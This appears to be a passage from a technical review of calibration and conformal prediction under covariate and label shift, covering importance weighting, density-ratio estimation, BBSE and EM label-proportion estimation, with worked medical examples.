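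Weill and Wang (2026) explain in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* that whether a model makes this kind of error depends partly on its type. If a model has a fixed set of parameters and some parameter values reproduce the posterior, maximum likelihood finds those values given enough source data, and adaptation is unnecessary. If no values reproduce it, the fitted model is an approximation weighted towards inputs common in the source. A more flexible model may be able to represent the posterior but needs regularization, a penalty that stops it from fitting noise. The best penalty for the source can be wrong for the target, especially where target inputs are common and source inputs are scarce.

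### When covariate shift leaves calibration alone

Dong and colleagues derived a necessary and sufficient condition for calibration to carry over, which they call the expectation consistency condition. *Under covariate shift, $P_S(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)=P_T(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)$ if and only if*

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\eta_k(X)\mid f(X)=q]=\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\eta_k(X)\mid f(X)=q].$$

For the proof, take either population and average over the inputs with prediction $q$:

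$$P(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=k\mid X,f(X))\mid f(X)=q\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[\eta_k(X)\mid f(X)=q].$$

The first equality is the law of total probability. The second holds because $X$ determines $f(X)$, so the prediction adds no information once the input is known. Under covariate shift, $\eta$ is the same function in both populations, so the left-hand sides agree exactly when the right-hand sides do. The same argument works for top-label or class-wise calibration, with the highest probability or a single label's probability in place of the whole list.

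In the two-group example, the average posterior among patients with a prediction of 0.7 is 0.7 in the source and 0.62 in the target, so the condition fails. The condition would hold if all patients with the same prediction had the same posterior, which would make the prediction a sufficient feature. It would also hold if groups A and B stayed equally common among patients with a prediction of 0.7, however much the rest of the population changed. Calibration therefore does not require the two input distributions to match.

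Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a single input $x$ that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −0.5 in the source and at 0.5 in the target. The posterior probability of the first label is $1-0.5|x|$, and the model predicts $1-0.25x^2$. (Both formulas give valid probabilities only for $x$ between −2 and 2, so the distributions need to be truncated there.) The model predicts 0.75 at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$, where the true probability is 0.5. The proportions of these two inputs differ greatly between the populations, but this does not affect the error.

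This model is badly calibrated in both populations, since it predicts 0.75 where the true probability is 0.5. The condition only makes the target as well calibrated as the source at each predicted value, so the average error can still change. If the target were centred at 1.5 instead, the condition would still hold, but the distribution of $|x|$ would differ from the source's. The gap between the prediction and the true probability is largest at $|x|=1$ and zero at 0 and 2, so its average would generally differ too.

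Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss that penalises differences between the source and target averages of $\eta$ among inputs with similar predictions. Since $\eta$ is unknown, they estimate it by adding a second output layer to the same network and training it on source labels. In their experiments this often gave the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, though the error was still 21.5% in one of the harder transfers. The estimate is a weak point because, if the network's features do not separate groups A and B, the second layer will also give both groups 0.7. The loss is then zero, although the model's predictions in the target are still 8 percentage points too high.

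### Importance-weighted calibration

The usual way to improve calibration is to adjust a trained model's outputs using held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the network's raw scores by a single number $\beta$ before converting them to probabilities, using the $\beta$ that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out data. This doesn't change which class the model ranks highest. But if the labelled data come from the source, the procedure finds the best $\beta$ for the source, which may not be the best for the target.

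Pampari and Ermon derive a version for the target. Let $\ell_\beta(x,y)$ be the loss on one example after the adjustment. Its average over the target equals its source average weighted by $W(x,y)$, the importance weight of an input-label pair. Under covariate shift, the posteriors in this weight cancel:

$$W(x,y)=\frac{P_T(x)\,P_T(y\mid x)}{P_S(x)\,P_S(y\mid x)}=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}=w(x).$$

The average loss in the target is therefore

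$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell_\beta(X,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w(X)\,\ell_\beta(X,Y)],$$

a weighted average over labelled source examples, with weights that depend only on the inputs.

In the two-group example, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for group A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for group B. Of 100 source patients, 40 in group A and 30 in group B have malignant tumours. After weighting, they count as 0.2 × 40 + 1.8 × 30 = 62 out of 100, so the adjustment replaces 0.7 with 0.62. The new value is correct on average for the target, but it is still too low for group A and slightly too high for group B, because an adjustment based only on the model's output must assign the same probability to all patients with the same output.

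Pampari and Ermon test the method on simulated data, where they know the true weights. Standard recalibration on source data works well on the source, but among target inputs with predictions between 0.7 and 0.8, nearly 100% are positive. Overall, this recalibration can make target predictions worse than leaving them unrecalibrated. Applying the true weights to the same source data gives probabilities close to those obtained with target labels.

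### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces prediction sets with a guaranteed coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, without assuming that the model is accurate. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, trains a model on part of the labelled data and calculates a score $s(x,y)$ for each of $n$ other labelled examples. The score measures how badly the label fits the prediction, for example by the absolute error. The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the $n$ scores and one additional score of infinity. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below this threshold.

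The guarantee relies on the new example coming from the same population as the others. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the method to a new example from the target. Suppose someone reveals all $n+1$ input-label pairs $z_j=(x_j,y_j)$ but not which one came from the target. If it was pair $i$, the probability of the data is

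$$P_T(z_i)\prod_{j\neq i}P_S(z_j)=w(x_i)\prod_{j}P_S(z_j),$$

because covariate shift makes $P_T(z_i)/P_S(z_i)$ equal to $w(x_i)$. The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so the chance that pair $i$ is the target pair is

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)}.$$

The target example's score is therefore a random draw from the $n+1$ scores with these probabilities, and it is at or below their weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The target label is unknown in practice, so the method replaces its score with infinity, which does not affect whether the true label is in the set.

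For example, suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors for nine source patients are 1, 2, ..., 9 days. Without weights, these nine errors and the new patient's unknown error each have probability 0.1. The threshold for 80% coverage is therefore 8 days, and the interval is the prediction plus or minus 8 days. Now suppose patients like those with errors of 7, 8 and 9 days are three times as common in the target, so they have a weight of 3, while the other source patients and the new patient have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 16. Errors of up to 8 days have a combined probability of 12/16 = 0.75, and errors of up to 9 days have 15/16 = 0.94, so the interval widens to plus or minus 9 days. If the new patient's weight were 5, the total would be 20 and the nine known errors would have a combined probability of only 0.75. This is below 0.8, so the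 threshold would be infinite and the interval would contain every possible length of stay.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and 5,000 random splits. At a nominal coverage of 90%, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases from the same population. Coverage fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift, and weighting by the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. But coverage varied more across splits with the weights than it had without the shift. The guarantee also holds only on average over target patients, so coverage can be lower for one group or diagnosis.

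### Where the weights fail

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that covariate shift must hold and that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well. Even when covariate shift holds, the ratio can cause three problems.

**Missing support.** Suppose 20% of target patients have inputs that never occur in the source. Their true weights are infinite, so weighted conformal prediction with exact weights would give them sets containing every label, which are correct but uninformative. Estimated weights are usually finite, and the sets may then look as informative as any others. If coverage is 90% for the remaining patients, overall coverage could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The assumption of an unchanged posterior also becomes unclear for patients outside the source support, because there is no source posterior to compare with the target's. *General Quantification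 of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) likewise describes the usual measure of a shift in $P(Y\mid X)$ as ill-defined when the supports do not match.

Researchers commonly estimate the target-to-source density ratio $w(x)$ by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, let $g(x)$ be the probability that an input comes from the source. By Bayes' rule, $g(x)=1/(1+w(x))$, so $w(x)=(1-g(x))/g(x)$. If $g(x)$ is 0.02, the weight is 49, and if it is 0.01, the weight is 99, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double a weight. The method therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities from this classifier to calibrate the original predictor. Researchers can check the classifier's calibration because they know which population each input came from.

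Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target calibration error in which the classifier's mean squared error in $g$ is multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. When $U=10$, this factor is 14,641. To keep this part of the bound below 0.01, the root-mean-square error in $g$ would have to be less than 0.001. The actual calibration error can be much smaller than the bound, but the bound guarantees little when the weights are large.

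**Exploding variance.** Even exact weights waste data if a few of them are much larger than the rest. A common rule of thumb for how many unweighted examples a weighted sample is worth is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n=n\,\frac{\bar w^{\,2}}{\overline{w^2}},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight in the sample and $\overline{w^2}$ is the average squared weight. If all the weights are equal, $\hat n=n$. If one weight is far larger than all the others combined, $\hat n$ is close to 1. For large samples, $\hat n$ is about $n/\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w(X)^2]$, because the average weight is 1.

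Suppose the source has $d$ independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, and each input's mean is higher by $\delta$ in the target. The weight is then

$$w(x)=\exp\Bigl(\delta\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j-\tfrac12 d\delta^2\Bigr).$$

The average of $\exp(tX_j)$ for a standard normal input is $\exp(t^2/2)$. Applying this with $t=2\delta$ to each of the $d$ inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w(X)^2]=e^{-d\delta^2}\cdot e^{2d\delta^2}=e^{d\delta^2}.$$

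With a shift of 0.5 in each of 20 inputs, $d\delta^2=5$ and $e^5$ is about 148, so 10,000 source examples are worth about 67.

| Inputs, each shifted by 0.5 | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,788 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 2,865 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 821 |
| 20 | 148 | 67 |
| 40 | 22,026 | below 1 |

In a real sample, $\hat n$ is never below 1. A value below 1 from the large-sample formula means that a few examples would carry almost all the weight. Each shift in the table is modest: the best possible classifier could tell source examples from target examples only 60% of the time from one input, but 87% of the time from 20. An estimate of 90% coverage has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 examples and about 3.7 with 67. Inputs in real data are usually correlated, which can weaken the effect, but an image has thousands of pixels rather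 than 20 inputs.

### Methods that avoid large weights

Distributionally robust learning lowers a model's confidence where source data are scarce. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, set up a game in which an opponent chooses the label probabilities that are worst for the model in the target, subject to matching certain averages in the source data. The best prediction against this opponent has the form

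$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{P_S(x)}{P_T(x)}\,\theta_y\cdot\phi(x)\right),$$

where $\phi(x)$ are the features and $\theta_y$ are the parameters for label $y$. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight, so a typical target input that is rare in the source has a ratio near zero instead of a huge weight. With two labels and a difference of 2 between their raw scores, the favoured label gets a probability of 0.88 if the ratio is 1 and 0.62 if it is 0.25.

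Lowering confidence for unfamiliar inputs is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because unfamiliar inputs are not always harder to predict. Suppose the features in the two-group example do not separate groups A and B, but the ratio does, at 5 for group A and 0.56 for group B. After fitting to the source's overall rate of 70%, the formula gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.55, reasonably close to the true 0.8 and 0.6. If the true probabilities were swapped, making the unfamiliar group B easier to diagnose, the source rate would still be 70% and the model would give the same probabilities. Its ECE in the target would be 0.25, compared with 0.08 for a model that gives everyone 0.7.

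Multicalibration instead tries to remove the hidden differences between groups before any shift occurs. For a yes/no label coded as 1 or 0, with $f(X)$ the predicted probability of 1, it requires

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[h(X,f(X))\,(Y-f(X))]\bigr|<\alpha$$

for every function $h$ in a chosen class, where $\alpha$ is now a small tolerance. A function $h$ could pick out the patients in group A with a prediction of 0.7. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, analyse an algorithm that searches for the function with the largest violation, adjusts the predictions to reduce it, and repeats until the violations are small. In the two-group example it would find errors of +0.1 for group A and −0.1 for group B and move the predictions to 0.8 and 0.6. These are right for any mix of the groups, and the algorithm needs no data from the target.

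The same approach can help with shifts that are more complicated than a change in the mix of two groups. Under covariate shift,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[h\,(Y-f)]=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w\,h\,(Y-f)],$$

so the error in the target is small if the class contains the product $w\,h$ or something close to it. Nobody has to estimate $w$, but the class must be rich enough to represent it, and every function added to the class needs labelled source data to support it. Ye and Li also found a trade-off between multicalibration and overall prediction error, which they control by stopping the algorithm early. In their simulations, random forests were often more accurate overall than linear models, but could have larger errors within subgroups.

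Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, use a related idea for prediction sets. They learn a threshold $q(x)$ that can differ between inputs, and include every label whose score is at or below it. For 90% coverage, their loss charges 0.9 for each unit by which the threshold falls short of the true label's score and 0.1 for each unit by which it exceeds it. At the minimum, a small change to the threshold in the direction of any allowed function $g(x)$ cannot reduce the average loss, so

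$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\bigl[g(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[s(X,Y)\le q(X)]-0.9\bigr)\bigr]=0.$$

If the class of allowed functions includes $w$, setting $g=w$ in this equation shows that coverage in the target is exactly 90%. This holds even if nobody knows which function in the class is $w$.

A large class of functions may overfit, so Joshi and colleagues add a penalty that pulls a multiple of the threshold, $\beta q$, towards $w$. At first sight this requires knowing $w$, but the squared distance expands to

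$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[(\beta q-w)^2]=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[q^2]-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[q]+\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w^2].$$

The first term is an average over source inputs and the second is an average over target inputs, so both are easy to estimate. The third doesn't depend on the threshold, so the method can omit it. With unlimited data, coverage falls short of 90% by at most the root-mean-square distance between $w$ and the closest function in the class.

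Joshi and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. A network trained on 37 laboratory experiments had to identify the treatment in 14 others, each of which served as the target in turn. Coverage deviated from the nominal 90% by an average of 1.56 percentage points for their method, 4.03 for weighted conformal prediction and 5.36 for ordinary split conformal prediction, with sets of similar size. Estimated weights therefore removed only about a quarter of the deviation in this test. The researchers assume that the link between image and treatment is the same in every experiment. In another test, on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, they divided the communities using only an input, so covariate shift holds by construction.

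Weill and Wang use the target inputs to choose the strength of regularization. They train candidate models on half of the source data and a separate model on the other half, which supplies provisional labels for the target inputs. They then select the candidate that best fits these labels. The labels have to be probabilities. Rounding a 0.6 probability of malignancy to 1, for example, leaves the predicted diagnosis unchanged but makes the selection favour candidates that are far too confident.

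### When the posterior does change

All of these corrections assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both populations, and whether that holds depends on what $X$ contains. Suppose the patient's group, A or B, is not recorded, and the recorded inputs have the same distribution in both groups. Changing the mix from 50/50 to 10/90 then leaves the input distribution unchanged, so every importance weight equals 1, but the posterior probability of malignancy given those inputs falls from 0.7 to 0.62. The patients and tumours are those of the original example, but without group membership in $X$ the change is no longer covariate shift. A prediction set containing only "malignant" would cover 70% of source patients and 62% of target patients, and weighting would not change the set.

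More generally, if $U$ is an unrecorded cause, the posterior in the target is

$$P_T(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P_T(u\mid x).$$

The first factor may be the same everywhere, but the second can change. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that such a cause usually affects both the inputs and the label directly. The causal arguments for covariate shift and label shift then both fail, and $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change at once.

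In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within each population, but an unrecorded cause had a different average in each. A linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope. Several methods designed to find relationships that hold across populations gave similar results. Adding a recorded variable that was informative about the unrecorded cause improved the predictions. A hospital that can't record genetic risk directly, for example, may still benefit from recording family history.

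Learned features can create the same problem even when the hospital does record the group. If a network's features discard this information, the weights calculated from them are all 1, and the correction again does nothing. This matters for the methods of Pampari and Ermon and of Park and colleagues, which avoid very large weights by calculating them from features that make the source and target hard to tell apart. Weights based on the full input account for every recorded difference but can have an enormous variance. Using only a few features makes the weights more stable, but they are then correct only if the posterior given those features is the same in both populations.

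The meaning of the label can change too. Suppose that among patients with certain measurements, 50% have a benign tumour, 20% a borderline one and 30% an invasive one. If one hospital records borderline tumours as malignant and another records them as benign, the posterior probability of a malignant label is 0.5 at the first and 0.3 at the second. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting who receives food stamps in the United States, where eligibility rules differ between states, so identical households can have different outcomes.

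When the label is a later outcome, treatment also matters. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a revised treatment protocol can change how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) identifies other possible causes: differences in the standard of care between centres, and unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations in tumours. Such changes may not show up in simple summaries of the data. In an example from *A generalized approach to label shift*, 30% of people have the disease in both populations and the two age groups are equally common, but the link between age and disease differs.

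### How often the posterior changes in real data

The best-known evidence comes from tabular data about people and places rather than from images. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied naturally occurring shifts in five datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most prevalent, although existing benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on covariate shift. They also warn that earlier findings about which algorithms work best may not hold when $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. The latest version, revised in August 2025 and now titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 60,000 configurations on five datasets, including methods designed to be robust to shifts.

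These results show that the posterior changes often enough to be a serious concern for tabular data. They do not show how often it changes across all applications, because the researchers chose the datasets and used only five. Testing many configurations makes the comparison of methods more reliable but adds no new populations. Covariate shift is more plausible for clear photographs, which often contain nearly everything needed to name the object, than for tables with few columns, which are likely to omit important causes of the label.

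In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tabular datasets. Models using all the available inputs outperformed models restricted to likely causes of the label, both in the original population and in new ones. Nastl and Hardt found no practical way to use causal methods for better predictions in new populations, and concluded that the assumptions behind these methods are unlikely to hold in the tabular data they studied. Reddy and colleagues later reported that hidden causes affecting both inputs and label are prevalent in the real tabular benchmarks they examined, and suggested that this helps explain Nastl and Hardt's results.

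The comparison of inputs is weaker evidence against covariate shift than it may seem. If the posterior given all the inputs were the same everywhere, a model using all of them should also do better than one using only some. To test the assumption directly, researchers need labels from both populations to compare outcomes for people with the same inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* offers estimators for the size of each kind of shift, with finite-sample guarantees. In a case as simple as the two-group example with unrecorded groups, about 150 labelled target patients would be enough to put the observed rate of 62% two standard errors below the predicted 70%.

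## Label shift: correcting probabilities for new class proportions

Under label shift, the posterior usually changes, so even a model that predicts it exactly in the source gives wrong probabilities in the target. For example, a cough is more likely to mean flu during an epidemic than before it, even though flu causes a cough just as often. If the new class proportions are known, a simple rule can correct every prediction without retraining the model.

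### The posterior correction

Label shift is the special case of factorizable joint shift in which the importance weight depends only on the label and equals the change in that label's proportion, $w(y)$. The earlier formula for the target posterior then becomes

$$P_T(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,P_S(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}w(y')\,P_S(y'\mid x)},\qquad w(y)=\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}.$$

Suppose that 1% of patients have a condition in the source and 5% in the target, and the source model gives a patient a probability of 0.10. The weights are 5 for having the condition and 0.95/0.99 = 0.96 for not having it, so the corrected probability is

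$$\frac{5\times 0.10}{5\times 0.10+0.96\times 0.90}\approx 0.37.$$

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, here 5.2. A probability of 0.20 becomes 0.57, so the more likely class also changes for some patients. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that a version of the formula for logistic regression dates back to at least 1979. Lenders often use the correction to recalibrate default probabilities because, unlike multiplying them all by a constant, it cannot push any of them above 1.

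The formula also works for a model that is calibrated in the source but does not predict the posterior. Since the prediction $f(X)$ depends only on the input, its distribution within each label is the same in both populations, and the formula holds with $f(X)$ in place of $X$. If the model has full-vector calibration, then $P_S(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)=q_k$, and therefore

$$P_T(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)=\frac{w(k)\,q_k}{\sum_j w(j)\,q_j},$$

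which is exactly the corrected prediction. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a calibrated model could lose its calibration simply because two groups of patients shared a prediction.

Weaker forms of calibration are not enough. In the earlier example with benign, borderline and invasive tumours, the model had class-wise but not full-vector calibration, and the three classes made up 70%, 15% and 15% of patients. Suppose they make up 40%, 15% and 45% of patients in the target population. For patients with predicted probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the correction gives a 35% probability of an invasive tumour, but only 20% of these patients have one.

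### Estimating the new proportions

The target data has no labels, so its class proportions must be estimated from its inputs. Both main methods use the outputs of a classifier trained on the source data.

Black box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, uses the classifier's best guesses. In the earlier example with large and small tumours, 250 of the oncology centre's 1,000 patients had a malignant tumour. Suppose a classifier calls every large tumour malignant. At the centre it flags 180 of the 250 malignant tumours (72%) and 120 of the 750 benign ones (16%). Under label shift, these rates also hold at the regional hospital, where it flags 216 of 1,000 patients. If a share $\pi$ of those patients have a malignant tumour, then

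$$0.72\,\pi+0.16\,(1-\pi)=0.216,$$

which gives $\pi=0.10$.

With more classes there are more equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source examples with prediction $i$ and label $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of target inputs with prediction $i$. Label shift implies $Cw=\mu$, so BBSE inverts the confusion matrix $C$ to get $w=C^{-1}\mu$. In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.12\\0.07&0.63\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{mal}}\\w_{\text{ben}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.216\\0.784\end{pmatrix}$$

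has the solution $w_{\text{mal}}=0.4$ and $w_{\text{ben}}=1.2$. As Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, the classifier may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible.

The second method, from a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts from a guess at the target proportions, usually the source proportions, and repeats two steps. The first applies the posterior correction to every target patient using the current guess. The second averages the corrected probabilities to get the next guess. For $m$ target inputs,

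$$\pi_y^{(t+1)}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{w_y^{(t)}f_y(x_i)}{\sum_z w_z^{(t)}f_z(x_i)},\qquad w_y^{(t)}=\frac{\pi_y^{(t)}}{P_S(y)}.$$

In the tumour example, the source posterior probability of malignancy is 0.6 for a large tumour and 0.1 for a small one. The algorithm then runs as follows.

| Round | Assumed share malignant | Corrected probability, large | Corrected probability, small | Average over 1,000 patients |
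|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.542 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.497 | 0.068 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.161 | 0.463 | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.036 | 0.100 |

The first average, 20.8%, is the share of cancers implied by assuming covariate shift for the same data. After about two dozen rounds, the estimate falls to within 0.1 percentage points of 10%. Tasche (2026) proves that no round can worsen the fit between the input distribution implied by the current estimate and the one observed in the target.

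### Why EM needs a calibrated classifier

The EM algorithm treats the classifier's outputs as the source posterior. Suppose an overconfident model gives large tumours a 0.74 probability of malignancy and small ones 0.04. Its average prediction at the oncology centre is still right, because 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.25. But its outputs imply that 0.3 × 0.74/0.25 = 88.8% of malignant tumours are large, instead of 72%, and 10.4% of benign ones, instead of 16%. The algorithm therefore stops where

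$$0.888\,\pi+0.104\,(1-\pi)=0.216,$$

at $\pi=0.143$ instead of 0.10.

If the proportions had not changed, 30% of tumours would be large and the same equation would give the correct 25%. The error is proportional to the size of the shift, so a trial run on source data would not reveal it. Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, where the error is the size of the shift multiplied by a factor that is zero only if the classifier is calibrated. They also prove that the estimate converges to the true proportions if the classifier has full-vector calibration and an invertible confusion matrix, and that class-wise calibration is not enough.

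BBSE would still find the correct 10% with the overconfident model, because it uses only the model's predicted classes. But for a large tumour, correcting the model's 0.74 with the right weights gives 0.49, when the true probability is 0.33. Using the EM estimate instead gives 0.59. The probabilities need calibrating on labelled source data before they are corrected, whichever method supplies the weights.

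Garg and colleagues describe experiments in which EM did worse than BBSE with the raw outputs of neural networks but much better after recalibration by temperature scaling with an added adjustment for each class. In their own tests, EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, depending on the shift. They attribute the difference to the information BBSE discards when it treats predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 as the same best guess.

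Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that needs only the most likely label to be right after the correction. It first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the other inputs in order of confidence, corrects each prediction using the proportions counted so far, and adds the most likely label to the count. The method beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs, where most predictions are confident and correct, but it can fail badly when labels are uncertain. In the tumour example, the most confident predictions are for the small tumours, and all of them are benign. The estimated share of malignant tumours therefore starts at 0%, and the correction keeps it there to the end.

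### When the classes are hard to tell apart

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives poor estimates if its outputs are similar for different classes. With two classes, BBSE computes

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\hat q-b}{a-b},$$

where $\hat q$ is the share of target patients flagged as malignant, $a$ is the share of malignant tumours that the classifier flags, and $b$ is the share of benign ones. Any error in $\hat q$ is divided by $a-b$. With 1,000 target patients and the rates above, $\hat q$ has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and $\hat\pi$ has one of 1.3/0.56 = 2.3. If the classifier flagged 50% of malignant and 40% of benign tumours, the standard error of $\hat\pi$ would be about 16 points, which is useless for estimating a share of 10%. Errors in $a$ and $b$ from a small source sample add to this.

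Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, extends the argument to any number of classes $K$ and any number $n$ of target inputs. The key quantity, $\Delta$, is the smallest distance between a mixture of some of the classes and a mixture of the others. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the tumour example, $\Delta=0.72-0.16=0.56$. If $\Delta=0$, two different sets of proportions produce the same inputs and no method can choose between them. If the classifier predicts the source posterior exactly, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$ the maximum likelihood estimate, which is what EM computes, satisfies

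$$c\,\Delta^2\,\lVert\hat\pi-\pi\rVert_1^2\le\frac{K\log(n/K)+\xi}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lVert\hat\pi-\pi\rVert_1$ adds up the errors in all the proportions. Halving the separation therefore doubles the bound on the error, and it takes roughly four times as many target inputs to compensate. The result describes how the error scales and is no use for computing error bars, because one of the constants behind it is about two million.

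Lecestre proves the same rate, with a worse constant, for a classifier that is calibrated but less informative than the posterior. If the classifier is not calibrated, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink as the target sample grows.

Lecestre also considers a target in which a share $\lambda$ of the inputs comes from none of the known classes. These inputs add $\lambda$ to the right-hand side of the bound, whatever they look like. The estimate is robust in that sense, but only to a small share of such inputs. With two classes and 10,000 target patients, $K\log(n/K)/n$ is about 0.0017, so the guarantee stays about as strong only if well under 0.2% of the patients come from outside the known classes.

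### Calibration error and prediction sets without target labels

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use the weights to check a model's calibration in the target. Among target patients with prediction $q$, the share with label $k$ is

$$P_T(Y=k\mid f(X)=q)=\frac{w(k)\,P_S(f(X)=q,\;Y=k)}{P_T(f(X)=q)}.$$

The probability in the numerator comes from labelled source data, and the denominator comes from unlabelled target inputs. For the uncorrected tumour model, the estimated share of malignant tumours among large ones is 0.4 × 0.18/0.216 = 0.33, while the model predicts 0.60. Among small tumours, the estimated share is 0.036 and the prediction is 0.10. Weighting the two gaps by the number of patients in each group gives an estimated calibration error of 0.108. LaSCal, a 2024 version of the work, also recalibrates the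 model by minimising this estimate.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimator on image collections that they resampled to change the class proportions, which guaranteed that label shift held. The estimates were reliable across models of different sizes, and better with the true weights than with estimated ones. Of the four ways they compared to estimate the weights, a regularized version of BBSE worked best, ahead of EM with recalibration, so the ranking from Garg and colleagues does not hold everywhere.

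Prediction sets need a similar adjustment. Under label shift, coverage within each class stays the same, but overall coverage changes with the class proportions. Suppose a method's sets contain the true label for 96% of benign and 72% of malignant tumours. If 25% of tumours are malignant, overall coverage is 90%. It rises to 93.6% in a population where 10% are malignant and falls to 84% where 50% are.

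Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapt weighted conformal prediction to this case. Each labelled source example gets the weight of its label. The new patient's weight depends on an unknown label, so the method computes a separate threshold for each possible label. Suppose seven source patients have benign tumours, with weight 1.2 each, and two have malignant tumours, with weight 0.4 each. If the new patient's tumour were benign, the patient would have 1.2/10.4 = 11.5% of the total weight. This exceeds the 10% that a 90% prediction set may miss, so every set must include "benign". If the tumour were malignant, the patient would have only 4.2% of the total weight, and the method can exclude "malignant" when its score is high enough. With thousands of source patients, the two thresholds are almost the same.

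Using the true weights guarantees the stated coverage for any sample size. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this guarantee for estimated weights only in the limit of large samples. In their three-class simulation and their test on wine quality data, unweighted prediction sets fell short of the stated coverage, and estimated weights raised coverage to nearly the level achieved with the true weights.

They also describe an alternative that does not require weights, in which a separate threshold is calibrated for each label on the source examples with that label. If coverage is at least 90% within every class, it is at least 90% for any mix of classes. However, the prediction sets are often larger, and each class needs at least nine examples before its threshold can exclude that class from a set at the 90% level.

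*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies numerical labels with weights proportional to $e^{\beta y}$, so a positive $\beta$ makes high values more common. If the source model predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior correction moves the mean to $\mu+\beta\sigma^2$ and leaves the variance unchanged. In a simulation with five inputs, unweighted 90% intervals covered only 83.9% of cases at the strongest shift, while all three weighted methods stayed at 90%.

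With 2,000 training examples, correcting the predictions after training gave the narrowest intervals. With 50 inputs and only 50 training examples, adjusting the model's parameters instead made the intervals up to 43% narrower. Choi treats $\beta$ as known, so these simulations do not test what happens when the weights are wrong.

### When inputs change within a class

Popordanoska and colleagues illustrate label shift with an outbreak in which flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Real outbreaks can violate the assumption of unchanged symptoms, because a new strain may cause different symptoms or people with mild symptoms may be more willing to get tested. Differences in equipment can also change the inputs within a class.

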